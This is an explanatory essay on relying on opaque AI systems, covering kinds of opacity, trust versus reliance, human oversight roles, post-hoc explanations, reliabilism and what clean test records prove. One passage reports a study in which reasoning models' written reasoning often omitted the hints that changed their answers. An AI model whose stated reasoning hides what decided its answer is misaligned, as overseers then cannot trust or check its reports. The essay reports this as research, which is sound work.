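# Relying on AI systems that users cannot see inside: trust, judgement and the role of the human handler

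## What makes an AI system opaque, and what it means to rely on one

An AI system is opaque, or a "black box", when its users can see what goes in and what comes out but not how one leads to the other. Anyone who asks a chatbot a question is using such a system, and a bank clerk who enters an applicant's details into a credit-scoring program may be too. If so, the clerk can act on the score or set it aside, but cannot follow the steps that produced it.

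People still rely on opaque systems, and it is hard to say when this is reasonable. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, the philosophers Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that a user's character, experience and practical judgement can partly compensate for opacity. In related work, Wood proposes that users treat such systems roughly as a dog handler treats a dog. Both proposals depend on what exactly a user cannot see and on what counts as relying on a system.

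### Written rules and learned models

Some AI systems are easy to understand. For decades, programmers built many of these using "symbolic" methods, in which they wrote rules for the program to apply. A hand-written credit rule might reject any applicant who has missed three payments in a year. Anyone who can read the rule can explain why it rejected a particular applicant and predict which applicants it will reject in future. If the rule is bad, a critic can point to the line that is wrong. Wood and Rebera therefore leave symbolic AI out of their argument, along with certain small learned models that are simple enough to inspect. However, a symbolic system with many thousands of interacting rules can also become too complex for anyone to follow.

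In machine learning, engineers write a procedure by which a program adjusts itself to examples, rather than writing the rule themselves. The program is usually a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. During training, the procedure feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, and shifts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. After many repetitions the network gives good outputs, but the weights have no labels to show what they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how such networks work inside, observes that designers specify "how models learn, but not what they learn".

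A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, does many calculations between input and output. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for beginners. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every list, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. The model then converts the final numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the whole calculation to produce another. A chat window shows the finished reply as one block, so the user sees none of these steps.

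Meta has published the weights of that model, some 70 billion numbers, but reading them one by one would not help anyone understand why the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome".

### Opaque to whom

The sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity in 2016. The first is secrecy, as when a company or a state does not disclose how its system works. The second is what Burrell called technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third is machine learning itself, because calculations over thousands of quantities at once do not match the way people reason, even people with full access and the right training. A bank's credit-scoring program can be opaque in all three ways. The bank may refuse to publish the program, and the clerk could not read it if the bank did. The bank's own engineers, who can see the code and understand it, may still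 be unable to say why the program gave one applicant a lower score than another. Disclosure would address the secrecy and training might help the clerk, but neither would help the engineers explain the score.

Wood and Rebera take from Burrell the point that opacity depends on users as well as on systems. Whether a program is a black box depends on who is looking at it, since a developer may understand what a clerk cannot. However, they think "illiteracy" is too narrow a word for the human side. A person can know how networks operate in general and still be unable to check a particular one, because it has more units and weights than anyone could work through. Developers may also retrain a system within weeks or months, replacing it before anybody has finished reviewing it. In these cases the system is opaque *in practice*, meaning that someone could in principle understand it, but the people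 who deal with it lack the training or time.

Wood and Rebera call a system opaque *in principle* when no human, including its developers, is in a position to understand it. They say this can happen when the mathematics or natural laws that govern the system are not yet known, or when it has many connected layers whose meaning or bearing on the task people cannot fully identify. It can also happen when the system is allowed to rewrite its own program while it operates, so nobody can be certain afterwards what code was running. They hold that, in virtually all systems trained on large datasets, core aspects of how the system works are opaque in both ways.

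"In principle" is a strong phrase for some of the opacity Wood and Rebera describe, which is better understood as opacity that nobody yet has the means to remove. Mathematics that nobody knows yet may be known in ten years, and an engineer could make a self-rewriting program keep a record of its changes. The distinction between opacity in practice and opacity in principle is still useful because the remedies differ. A hospital or a bank can reduce the first by hiring experts and giving them time, but reducing the second requires new research.

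That research has progressed, but not far enough to help most users. Barez and colleagues conclude that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do and are hard to apply to the largest ones. Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, and estimates that roughly 90% of the units in one open language model have one main job, counting each unit's positive and negative activity separately. But knowing what the parts respond to is still far from knowing why the model gave a particular answer. The tools also require technical expertise, as Lincroft and colleagues note. They built a simpler tool and compared it with an existing teaching tool among 61 non-experts, but the results on what people had learned were inconclusive.

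Opacity is a matter of degree. Wood and Rebera use the philosopher Hendrik Kempt's definition of it as "the degree of unknown elements in a machine". Users can learn a fair amount about a system without knowing how it gets from input to output. For example, a doctor may not know how a program reads an X-ray but still know that its makers trained it only on adults, which is a good reason for caution when the patient is a child.

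### Reliance and how it fails

Relying on a system means acting on its output or letting it act. Trust is an attitude of confidence in a system's competence or in something more like its sincerity. People can rely on a system they don't trust, like a clerk who thinks a program's credit scores are nonsense but uses them because the employer insists.

A spelling and grammar checker shows how reliance can go wrong. Suppose a writer types that a lawyer was "discrete" about a client's affairs, and the checker suggests "discreet". The suggestion is correct, so accepting it is appropriate reliance. A page later, the writer mentions three "discrete" groups of patients, meaning separate ones, and the checker suggests "discreet" again. Accepting this suggestion is over-reliance, which means going along with a wrong output. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct output, as a writer tired of the checker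 might do with the suggestion about the lawyer.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. A writer shows this bias if they know the difference between the two words, look at the sentence about the patients, and still click "accept" because the checker has underlined something. Over-reliance also has other causes. A writer who has never learned the difference will make the same mistake without ignoring any evidence, and learning what the words mean would help them more than a warning about machines.

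The bias can also affect writers when the checker marks nothing on a page, because they may assume the page is clean and not reread it. Psychologists call it an omission error when a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out, and a commission error when a person follows a wrong prompt.

Opacity makes both errors harder to guard against. An old-fashioned spelling checker compares each word with a list. Its users can work out that it will pass "form" where they meant "from", since both words are on the list, and they can reread for such slips. A checker that runs on a large learned model will catch many of these slips, but it will miss others and may introduce a few. It makes fewer mistakes than the older checker, but they are harder to anticipate because users have no list to reason from.

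These definitions judge each act by whether the output was right, which the user often finds out later or never. A user can reason carefully and still accept a wrong output, or be careless and get lucky. Counts of over-reliance therefore measure results more than the quality of anyone's reasoning. A writer can also easily avoid under-relying by accepting every proposal the checker makes, or avoid over-relying by switching it off. Which failure is worse depends on the harm each does. A wrong word in a letter does little harm either way, but overlooking a tumour and operating on a healthy patient do very different kinds of harm.

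### In the loop and on the loop

Organisations that use opaque systems commonly try to contain these failures by giving a person a fixed role in the process. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot complete its task until somebody acts. For instance, the credit program produces a score, but the clerk must approve the loan before it goes out. With a *human on the loop*, the system runs by itself while somebody monitors it and can step in, as when the program grants loans automatically but a supervisor can suspend it. A system is autonomous when it performs an important task that would normally call for human judgement and nobody supplies input or oversight at the time.

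The arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Loans are held up if a clerk in the loop is inattentive, but they all go through, good and bad, if a supervisor on the loop is inattentive.

Wood and Rebera warn that neither position guarantees that the person can actually intervene. The person may understand the system or its effects too poorly to know when something is wrong, or may be unable to watch every step that matters. Some processes are too fast for any human to intervene, such as high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell in fractions of a second. Automation bias can also make people disinclined to object, even when they have the authority and the time. A clerk who has to approve several hundred scores a day is formally in the loop, but may be approving them without judging them.

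### The unarmed person

Wood and Rebera give an example that combines opacity and autonomy. Security services use an object-recognition system, trained by machine learning, to flag possible threats in video. Because the system is opaque, its users cannot predict all of its outputs. It then flags an unarmed person. Something in the training data or in the patterns the network learned caused the mistake, and perhaps nobody could have foreseen it.

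In the first case, the system can only flag a possible weapon, and a human must decide what to do. An officer checks the footage, sees that the person is unarmed, and takes no further action. The officer never learns why the system made the mistake and does not need to, because the footage is independent evidence of whether the person has a weapon. Opacity does comparatively little harm when users have such evidence and time to consult it, because they can check an answer without knowing how the system reached it.

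The good ending depends on the officer looking carefully. An officer who has just received a threat alert may mistake a telephone for a gun, which would be automation bias with much graver results than a misspelt letter. The example also covers only false alarms. If the system had failed to flag an armed person, the officer would have received no alert and had nothing to review.

Now suppose the same recognition system is part of an autonomous weapon, which can select and attack whatever the system identifies as a threat. If the system makes the same mistake, the weapon fires without anyone checking the footage first. The weapon may also be out of communication range, in which case its operators could not call off the attack.

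With nobody checking at the time, users can protect against mistakes only by restricting the weapon in advance. If they knew that the system tended to mistake long-handled tools for rifles, they could keep it away from farms and building sites. Wood and Rebera argue that users of an opaque system may not know which mistakes are possible, or why they would occur, and so cannot set limits that would prevent them. Testing can reveal some of these mistakes without anyone seeing inside the system, but only if the tests include the relevant cases, such as a farmer carrying a hoe.

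## Whether trusting a system requires seeing inside it

Soldiers who deploy an autonomous weapon have to decide beforehand whether to trust it, even if they cannot see how it picks its targets. Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that such trust can be reasonable because trust does not require transparency. An obvious objection is that people have no basis for trusting something nobody understands. The force of this objection depends partly on what "trust" means, because people use the word for several different attitudes.

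### What people mean by trust

The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman made a questionnaire from the words people use for trust, as they describe in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023). They cut 62 initial items to 16, which the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists in four groups. The "reliable" group includes "predictable" and "consistent", the "capable" group includes "skilled" and "competent", the "sincere" group includes "genuine" and "candid", and the "ethical" group includes "principled" and "has integrity". Malle and Ullman call the first two groups performance trust and the other two moral trust. Someone who asks whether they can trust a system may therefore be asking about up to four different qualities.

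The division into two kinds has better support than the division into four. In Ullman and Malle's *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), 798 participants considered a robot in one of four scenarios. The robot's behaviour then changed for better or worse in reliability, capability, ethics or sincerity, which made 32 conditions. Each kind of change affected the ratings, but the overall pattern fitted two dimensions best, one combining reliability and capability and the other combining ethics and sincerity. People apparently distinguish a robot's performance from its morals more sharply than they distinguish its capability from its reliability.

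Wood uses the four groups to argue that nobody can rank weapons on a single scale of trustworthiness. One weapon might find and hit enemy vehicles almost every time but take no account of nearby civilians. Another might hold its fire when it estimates that a strike would kill too many of them. The second weapon strikes less reliably, but only because its designers built in restraint, which the law of war often requires. Wood adds that trustworthiness also depends on the mission. Peacekeepers might find a highly lethal drone untrustworthy, while an army fighting another army might trust it completely.

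The example is not clear-cut, because a weapon's reliability depends on how its task is defined. The restrained weapon is less reliable at hitting vehicles, but it may be more reliable at hitting them only when the law allows it. What Wood calls the ethical side of a machine could then be its performance on a better-described task. Moral trust in machines would be easier to establish, since testers could check that performance like any other, but it would be something less than the moral trust people have in each other.

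### Whether machines can only be relied on

Many philosophers think that a machine cannot earn trust. Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trust from reliance with the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. They relied on his habits without trusting him to keep them, so if he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. According to *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), a paper on whether the concept of honesty applies to AI, it is widely accepted that trust is reliance plus some extra factor. Philosophers disagree about what that factor is.

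Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that AI is not the kind of thing that can be trusted, on any plausible account of trust. Ryan grants that we can be confident in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. On the rational account, which treats trust as a prediction from past behaviour, that is enough for trust. But Ryan thinks this account describes only reliance. Ryan illustrates the difference with a borrowed case, in which a sexist employer treats female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can predict his behaviour and plan around it, but it would be odd to say that they trust him.

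According to Ryan, real trust also depends on why the trusted party acts. On one view, they must act from goodwill, moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. On another, they must recognise a commitment and deserve blame if they break it. Ryan holds that current AI meets neither condition because it has no feelings and cannot bear responsibility. There is also a practical worry that if people say a self-driving car betrayed their trust, they may stop asking what its manufacturer did wrong.

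Ryan thinks people rely on dogs, as they do on computers and lifts, rather than trust them. On this view, an owner who comes home to a shredded couch is disappointed in the dog but has not been betrayed. Wood, by contrast, thinks that handlers and dogs share moral forms of trust, including sincerity. If Ryan is right, the animal partnerships on which Wood models the use of AI may involve only reliance.

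Ryan's view conflicts with everyday language. As Viehoff (2023) observes, people readily talk of trusting Google Maps to find the fastest route, or of not trusting a robot vacuum cleaner to clean properly. Ryan can reply that this is loose talk, but Kelp and Simion (2024) give a more substantial objection in *Trustworthy AI*. They argue that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and that things with functions have obligations of a sort. A heart *should* pump blood, and in the same sense a diagnostic program should detect the cancers it was built to detect. The program is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do this under normal conditions.

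Kelp and Simion also question whether only people can betray us. They use the philosopher Katherine Hawley's example of a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You may predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but he doesn't owe them to you, so you cannot feel betrayed if he doesn't bring them. On this reading, trust involves an expectation about what somebody *ought* to do. If that is all it involves, a machine with a function can disappoint that kind of expectation.

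A system's function may not be what its users care about. Critics of Kelp and Simion raise the case of YouTube's recommender system, whose designers optimised it to keep people watching. It might do that well while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching but not at preventing conspiracy theories. The reply is consistent, but on this view a user who hears that a system is "trustworthy" learns little without also knowing what it is trustworthy at and who chose that function.

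A user deciding whether to act on an output does not need to settle much of this dispute. Ryan agrees that we can reasonably be confident in an AI system's competence, and performance trust is little more than that confidence. The dispute matters more for moral trust. A restrained weapon may behave as a decent soldier would, but it does not hold its fire *for the sake of* the civilians, and on Ryan's view we could trust it morally only if it did.

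### The argument that trust does not need transparency

Wood's argument has two halves. One concerns machines and the other concerns people:

1. Suppose that testers try an opaque military system in a great many conditions and it always does what its designers intended. They can judge it capable.
2. The more conditions it gets through without failing, the more reliable they can judge it to be.
3. If it always holds back when targets are unclear or when it would probably harm many civilians, they can even judge it ethical, though Wood admits that the word sits awkwardly on a machine.
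4. An opaque system can therefore earn at least three of the four kinds of trust.
5. People trust one another in all four ways, and nobody can see into another person's mind.
6. So trust does not require transparency.

Wood doubts that an AI system could be sincere, since users may regard any signs of sincerity it gives as mere programming. A later version of Malle and Ullman's questionnaire includes "transparent" as a part of moral trust, but the word there belongs with honesty and candour, so it need not contradict Wood's conclusion. A person can be candid about what they know without anyone being able to inspect their brain.

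Trust in the machine depends on its test record, and how much a good record can establish is a large question. Restraint is especially hard to test for. A weapon might hold its fire in every trial with civilians because the civilians were all brightly dressed, and then fire on a family in dark coats. Testers would want to know why a human soldier held his fire, because his reason would help them predict what he will do next time. If they can't see why a weapon held its fire, they have to vary the trials until explanations other than the presence of civilians become unlikely.

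The philosopher Sam Baron thinks that a sound body of past cases can justify trust in a system nobody can explain, while the philosopher James Fan thinks that opacity disqualifies the system. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, largely sides with Baron and finds the case for such trust stronger than Fan allows. In medicine, however, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that a doctor who relies on an opaque system in a high-stakes case, even an accurate one, may hold a correct belief about the patient without *knowing* it to be correct. If they are right, a system's good record may justify acting on its output without entitling the doctor to claim knowledge of the diagnosis.

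### Whether people are black boxes too

Step 5 is the most contestable part of Wood's argument. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, disputes the common idea that experts and AI systems are both black boxes and so deserve the same blind trust from non-experts. Wood's comparison leaves out at least three differences between people and machines.

Because people share a psychology, a patient who cannot see into a nurse's mind still knows what tiredness does to attention, and will think it wise to double-check a dose at the end of a night shift. Nobody has a similar sense of what makes an image-recognition network mistake a hoe for a rifle. People can also question each other. A patient can ask a surgeon what will happen without a recommended operation, and a vague answer is informative. Surgeons are also accountable to others and can lose their licence for carelessness,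 which gives the patient a reason for trust that does not depend on knowing how the surgeon thinks.

These differences weaken Wood's conclusion less than they first seem to. Shared psychology, questioning and accountability give people grounds for trusting each other without seeing inside each other's minds, so the human case still shows that people can trust without transparency. The differences do undermine the idea that an opaque machine deserves the same trust as an opaque person. The machine's users lack some of these grounds and need something to replace them. Wood proposes long familiarity with the particular system.

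Institutions might also make up for some of what users cannot see. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that scientists cannot take proper responsibility for the results of opaque AI, and that this breaks the chain of trust science depends on. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) accepts that science needs trust between people but denies that opacity prevents them from taking responsibility. A hospital, for example, can take responsibility for a program it has tested, just as it does for doctors whose thoughts it cannot read.

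Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to Boisseau in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that the comparison with experts was meant to show that people can be right to defer to AI, not that AI is an expert. They suggest that AI may be a new sort of thing, partly a scientific instrument and partly an expert. This seems a sensible way to read Wood as well, although it leaves open how much people should defer to a given system.

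Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They review evidence that much human decision-making has transparency problems too. A loan officer may sincerely cite an applicant's income as the reason for a decision when the real reason was the applicant's accent.

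Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, opposes an argument with two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want opaque AI to be more transparent. The second premise looks weak even if the first is true, because poor human explanations might be a reason to demand better ones from everybody. Scale also matters, since one loan officer's prejudice affects the people who come to that desk, but a flaw in a widely sold scoring program can affect applicants at every bank that bought it. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard and specify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people.

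The double-standard charge is strongest when the opaque system is better at the job than people are. The psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues argue that society may lose out if it demands more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people "that we delude ourselves to understand". The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, agrees but notes that the argument depends heavily on the algorithm really being more accurate. Each use therefore needs its own evidence that it is.

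### What a user may need instead

Many people who say they distrust black boxes may not want to look inside them. Respondents in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) found a system more trustworthy if qualified people would check its output. They often had in mind experts in a subject such as medicine, rather than in computing. A dermatologist can look at a mole that a program has flagged, much as the security officer looked at the footage.

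Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, defend this preference on philosophical grounds. They distinguish transparency from "justifiability", by which they mean an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is *correct*. They argue that justifiability does more than transparency for fairness, trust and people's ability to contest a decision. An algorithm can have one without the other. A complete record of the calculations behind a refused loan would show how the program reached its answer, but the applicant would still not know whether the refusal was right. Conversely, a machine's proof can convince a mathematician that a theorem is true even if she doesn't know how the machine came up with it.

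More openness does not always produce more trust. Freiman, McAndrews and colleagues (2025), in *‘Opacity’ and ‘Trust’*, find that the relationship depends on context. One reason, Wood suggests, is that a system that explains everything will sometimes give explanations that users can tell are wrong, and this may reduce trust more than silence would have. But if the explanation is wrong because the system is, a user who becomes suspicious has learned something useful. The aim should be for users to rely on the system appropriately, and measuring only whether their trust rose does not show whether they do.

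### How explanations are made

Engineers often try to compensate for opacity by explaining a system's decisions after the fact. Suppose a bank's neural network refuses a loan. A second program makes many slightly altered copies of the application, some with a higher income and others with one fewer missed payment. It runs each copy through the network and records how the score changes. It then fits a simple formula to the results, in which each detail of the application adds or subtracts points. The details with the largest numbers are reported as the reasons for the refusal. For images, similar methods produce a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that most affected the result.

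The simple formula approximates the network's behaviour for applications close to this one, but does not reproduce its calculation. If missed payments count heavily only for people who have recently moved, a formula that gives each detail a fixed number of points will not show this clearly. Some of the altered copies may also describe applicants who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years at the same employer, and the network's scores for them may mean very little. A formula that matched the network in every case would solve the problem, but then the bank could use the formula instead of the network.

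Another weakness of heatmaps is that they show where the evidence for a classification is, but not what that evidence is. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, recounts an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. A network analysed a picture of a dog, and a program drew one heatmap of the evidence that it was a Siberian husky and another of the evidence that it was a transverse flute. The two maps looked very similar, but someone who saw only the husky map might have found it reassuring.

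Language models can explain themselves in ordinary sentences, and many now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can affect the answer, because a model draws on the text it has already produced. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the reasoning also includes what influenced the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are dated, but the experiment shows that written reasoning can omit what decided the answer.

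A bad explanation, though meant to help, can also cause under-reliance. *Predicting without explaining* (2024), from the research lab of the French data protection authority (CNIL), warns that a misleading justification could lead a medical expert to reject a correct suggestion.

### Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

Early experiments gave little support to the idea that explanations help people catch an AI system's mistakes by revealing bad reasons. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answer law-school admission questions. Advice from an AI system about as accurate as the participants improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Participants who saw explanations were more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

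Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the likely cause, with 73% accuracy when unaided. Predictions from a good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when shown with heatmaps on the chest X-rays. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one skewed towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients. Predictions from the biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heatmaps, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So the heatmaps did not clearly protect clinicians from bad advice, although they could show that a model relied on the wrong parts of an X-ray.

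Both studies used systems much weaker than today's, but research on chatbots has found a similar pattern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions along with a language model's answers, some of which were wrong. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but they relied less on incorrect answers when these came with sources or when the explanation contained contradictions.

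That last result suggests that an explanation is useful when it gives readers a source they can check or a contradiction they can spot without knowing how the model works. An explanation that merely sounds sensible makes the answer more persuasive without giving readers either. Timing may matter too. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes a design that gives explanations only when the AI is fairly confident, so that they don't make its less certain answers more persuasive, and reports that the design helped people adjust their trust.

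### Explanations for people who know the system

Wood thinks explanations mostly benefit engineers, who can use them to find out why a system failed and repair it. An explanation is no use during a mission if the weapon acts unsupervised. Soldiers who do supervise a weapon may have only seconds to decide, too little time to study a detailed explanation, and a short one may leave out the factor that matters.

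Wood argues in a 2024 article that even with more time, an explanation helps only someone who already knows the system. Wood's Labrador, Buddy, for example, has at least six kinds of sniffing. One means that he has found food and hopes to reach it before anybody stops him, and Wood must then put him on the leash at once, since some human food is poisonous to dogs. Wood could accurately describe this sniffing to a stranger as "faster and more frantic", but that would not help someone who does not know how Buddy normally sniffs and would have to ask what it is faster than.

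The same could be true of heatmaps. A radiologist who has seen a program's maps for hundreds of patients may notice that a new one looks unusual and examine the X-ray more carefully. A newcomer has nothing to compare it with. The experienced radiologist is treating the map as part of the program's familiar behaviour rather than as an account of its reasoning, so the map could be a useful warning even if it misdescribed what the network had calculated.

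In the later article, Wood writes that explanations could help a handler who knows a system well to predict it, but could also create false security and dull the handler's own sense that something is wrong. Wood calls for research on real teams. The experiments above cannot settle whether explanations help such handlers, because Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians knew medicine but were new to the models advising them, and Bansal and colleagues' participants had only the length of a study to get used to theirs. Their results fit Wood's prediction that explanations do little for people new to a system. To test whether explanations do more for people who know a system well, researchers would have to give the same explanations to newcomers and long-standing users and compare how often each group catches the system's mistakes.

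## What a track record can and cannot establish

People who cannot see why a system does what it does can still count how often it is right. An army testing a weapon, a hospital trying out a diagnostic program and a passenger about to get into a driverless car all depend on a record of past cases. Reliabilism, the philosophical view that best supports them, holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is usually right. Most people cannot explain how their eyes work, but they are justified in believing that there is a cup on the table because their eyesight is usually accurate in good light.

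### Reliabilism for machines

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who developed the view, compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A bad machine may make a good cup by luck, but only the owner of a reliable one can expect another good cup tomorrow.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised the problem of opacity for computer simulations, which scientists use to study things like epidemics and the climate. He called a process *essentially* opaque if human limits prevent a person from ever knowing every step that bears on whether the result is right. Nobody can check all the steps of a large simulation the way mathematicians can often check a proof line by line. In a 2004 passage quoted in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology*, Humphreys concluded that scientists must stop insisting on transparency in computational science, but he left open what should replace it. Physicists were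 already using some simulations that were inscrutable in practice, as the academic blog Crooked Timber points out.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, propose a replacement that they call computational reliabilism. Researchers are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that it is:

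- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks that its results match measurements of the real world.
- *Robustness.* Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree. One team compared an epidemic model that represents individual Italians with another that divides the population into map cells.
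- *A history of successes and failures.*
- *Expert knowledge*, which Durán and Formanek consider weak evidence by itself.

A track record is only part of the case for trusting a simulation, which can also be checked against the equations it is supposed to solve. Nobody wrote down such equations for a neural network, so there is less to verify, and trust has to depend more on the track record.

The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although it is still uncertain how it works. Studies of patients justify these prescriptions by showing that the drugs help, whereas some treatments with a convincing theory behind them have turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that doctors should care more about whether a diagnostic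 program is accurate than whether anyone can explain it, provided they use it only for tasks on which researchers have properly tested it. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), which Durán co-wrote, likewise argues that reliability gives doctors reasons to trust the results of medical AI.

The comparison with drugs is a good one, but it sets a high standard. A drug trial measures whether patients get better, whereas developers often test a diagnostic program only on whether its answers match old records. Lithium is also the same in every hospital, while a program may change or receive images from a different scanner. These differences don't refute London's principle, but they mean that a program needs evidence as strong as a drug's, and needs it more often.

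### Objections to relying on reliability

One objection to simple reliabilism is that a process can be reliable without its user having any reason to think so. If a doctor relies on a program because its logo looks professional, and the program happens to be excellent, simple reliabilism counts the doctor's beliefs as justified, which seems too generous. Durán and Formanek avoid this by requiring anyone who vouches for the program to be able to give reasons for trusting the tests that showed it to be reliable, though the doctor need not understand the program's steps.

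But those tests may depend on other software that nobody can follow either. Durán and Formanek accept that trust requires a chain of reliable processes, and they admit they cannot say where it ends. Science has the same difficulty with its other instruments, so this problem is less serious than it sounds. If a program predicts which patients will develop pneumonia, the patients' later health provides a check that doesn't depend on the program.

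A harder objection is that a high score can mean little. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to identify criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photos, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.95 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" assigned at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photos.

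Durán argues that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for believing that anyone is a criminal based on their face. A difference between two sets of photos might come from how somebody collected them, for example, rather than from a difference between criminals and other people. Durán also says that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" but a tendency to be right across a suitable range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. A record is evidence of that tendency, but it can be poor evidence if its cases are too few or too similar.

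A defender of reliabilism can accept all this and say that the network was reliable at sorting those photos and unreliable at identifying criminals. But then somebody has to decide which process a track record describes. A driverless car passing roadworks at night is driving, driving on a motorway, and driving past traffic cones in the dark, and it may be very good at driving in general but bad at driving past cones in the dark. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and they have not agreed on a solution. In practice, a user can ask how the system has performed on the narrowest description of the task that fits the case at hand and includes only details that could plausibly affect the result, although a narrower description leaves fewer past cases to judge from.

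### How much a clean record proves

If a system's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of passing all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. Unless *n* is very small, the 5% value of *p* is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

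The system's "95% upper bound" after 3,000 clean tests is therefore 3/3,000, or 1 failure in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests alone cannot show that. If a bank used the system for 100,000 decisions a day, the record would be compatible with 100 mistakes a day. Testers would need three million clean tests to lower the bound to one in a million. A single failure among the original 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000.

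The bound is much weaker for unusual cases. Suppose 1% of the tests, or 30 of them, involved children. Thirty clean tests give a bound of about 10%, so a record that limits the overall failure rate to 1 in 1,000 still allows the system to be wrong about one child in ten. If no children were in the tests, the record sets no limit on how often the system fails with them.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
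| --- | --- |
| 30 | about 1 in 10 |
| 300 | about 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

All of these figures assume that the tests were independent and that future cases will resemble them. Three common situations break the assumptions.

A program's failure rate can change when it is used in a new setting, even if the program stays the same. Imagine a diagnostic program that is always right about adults but wrong about 5% of children. If only 30 of its 3,000 tests involved children, it would have roughly a 1-in-5 chance of passing them all. In the hospital that tested it, where 1% of patients are children, it makes one mistake in 2,000 cases. In a second hospital, where half the patients are children, it makes one mistake in 40, which is 50 times the rate at the first.

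A new setting can also make an unchanged error rate more harmful. About 40% of the people in Wu and Zhang's photos were in the "criminal" group. Suppose a classifier really did classify 95% of each group correctly, and the police used it on a crowd of 10,000 people that included 100 criminals. It would flag 95 criminals and 495 innocent people. Most of the people flagged would be innocent, even though the same classifier had looked impressive on a sample with a much higher proportion of criminals.

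After developers retrain a model, tests of the old version are evidence about the new one only if the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged, which is hard to tell in an opaque network. An update can also make what users have learned about the system's weak points out of date. Rerunning the old tests helps, but a version that developers have adjusted until it passes them may do worse on new ones. Similarly, many police forces recertify detection dogs at intervals because the dogs' skills can drift.

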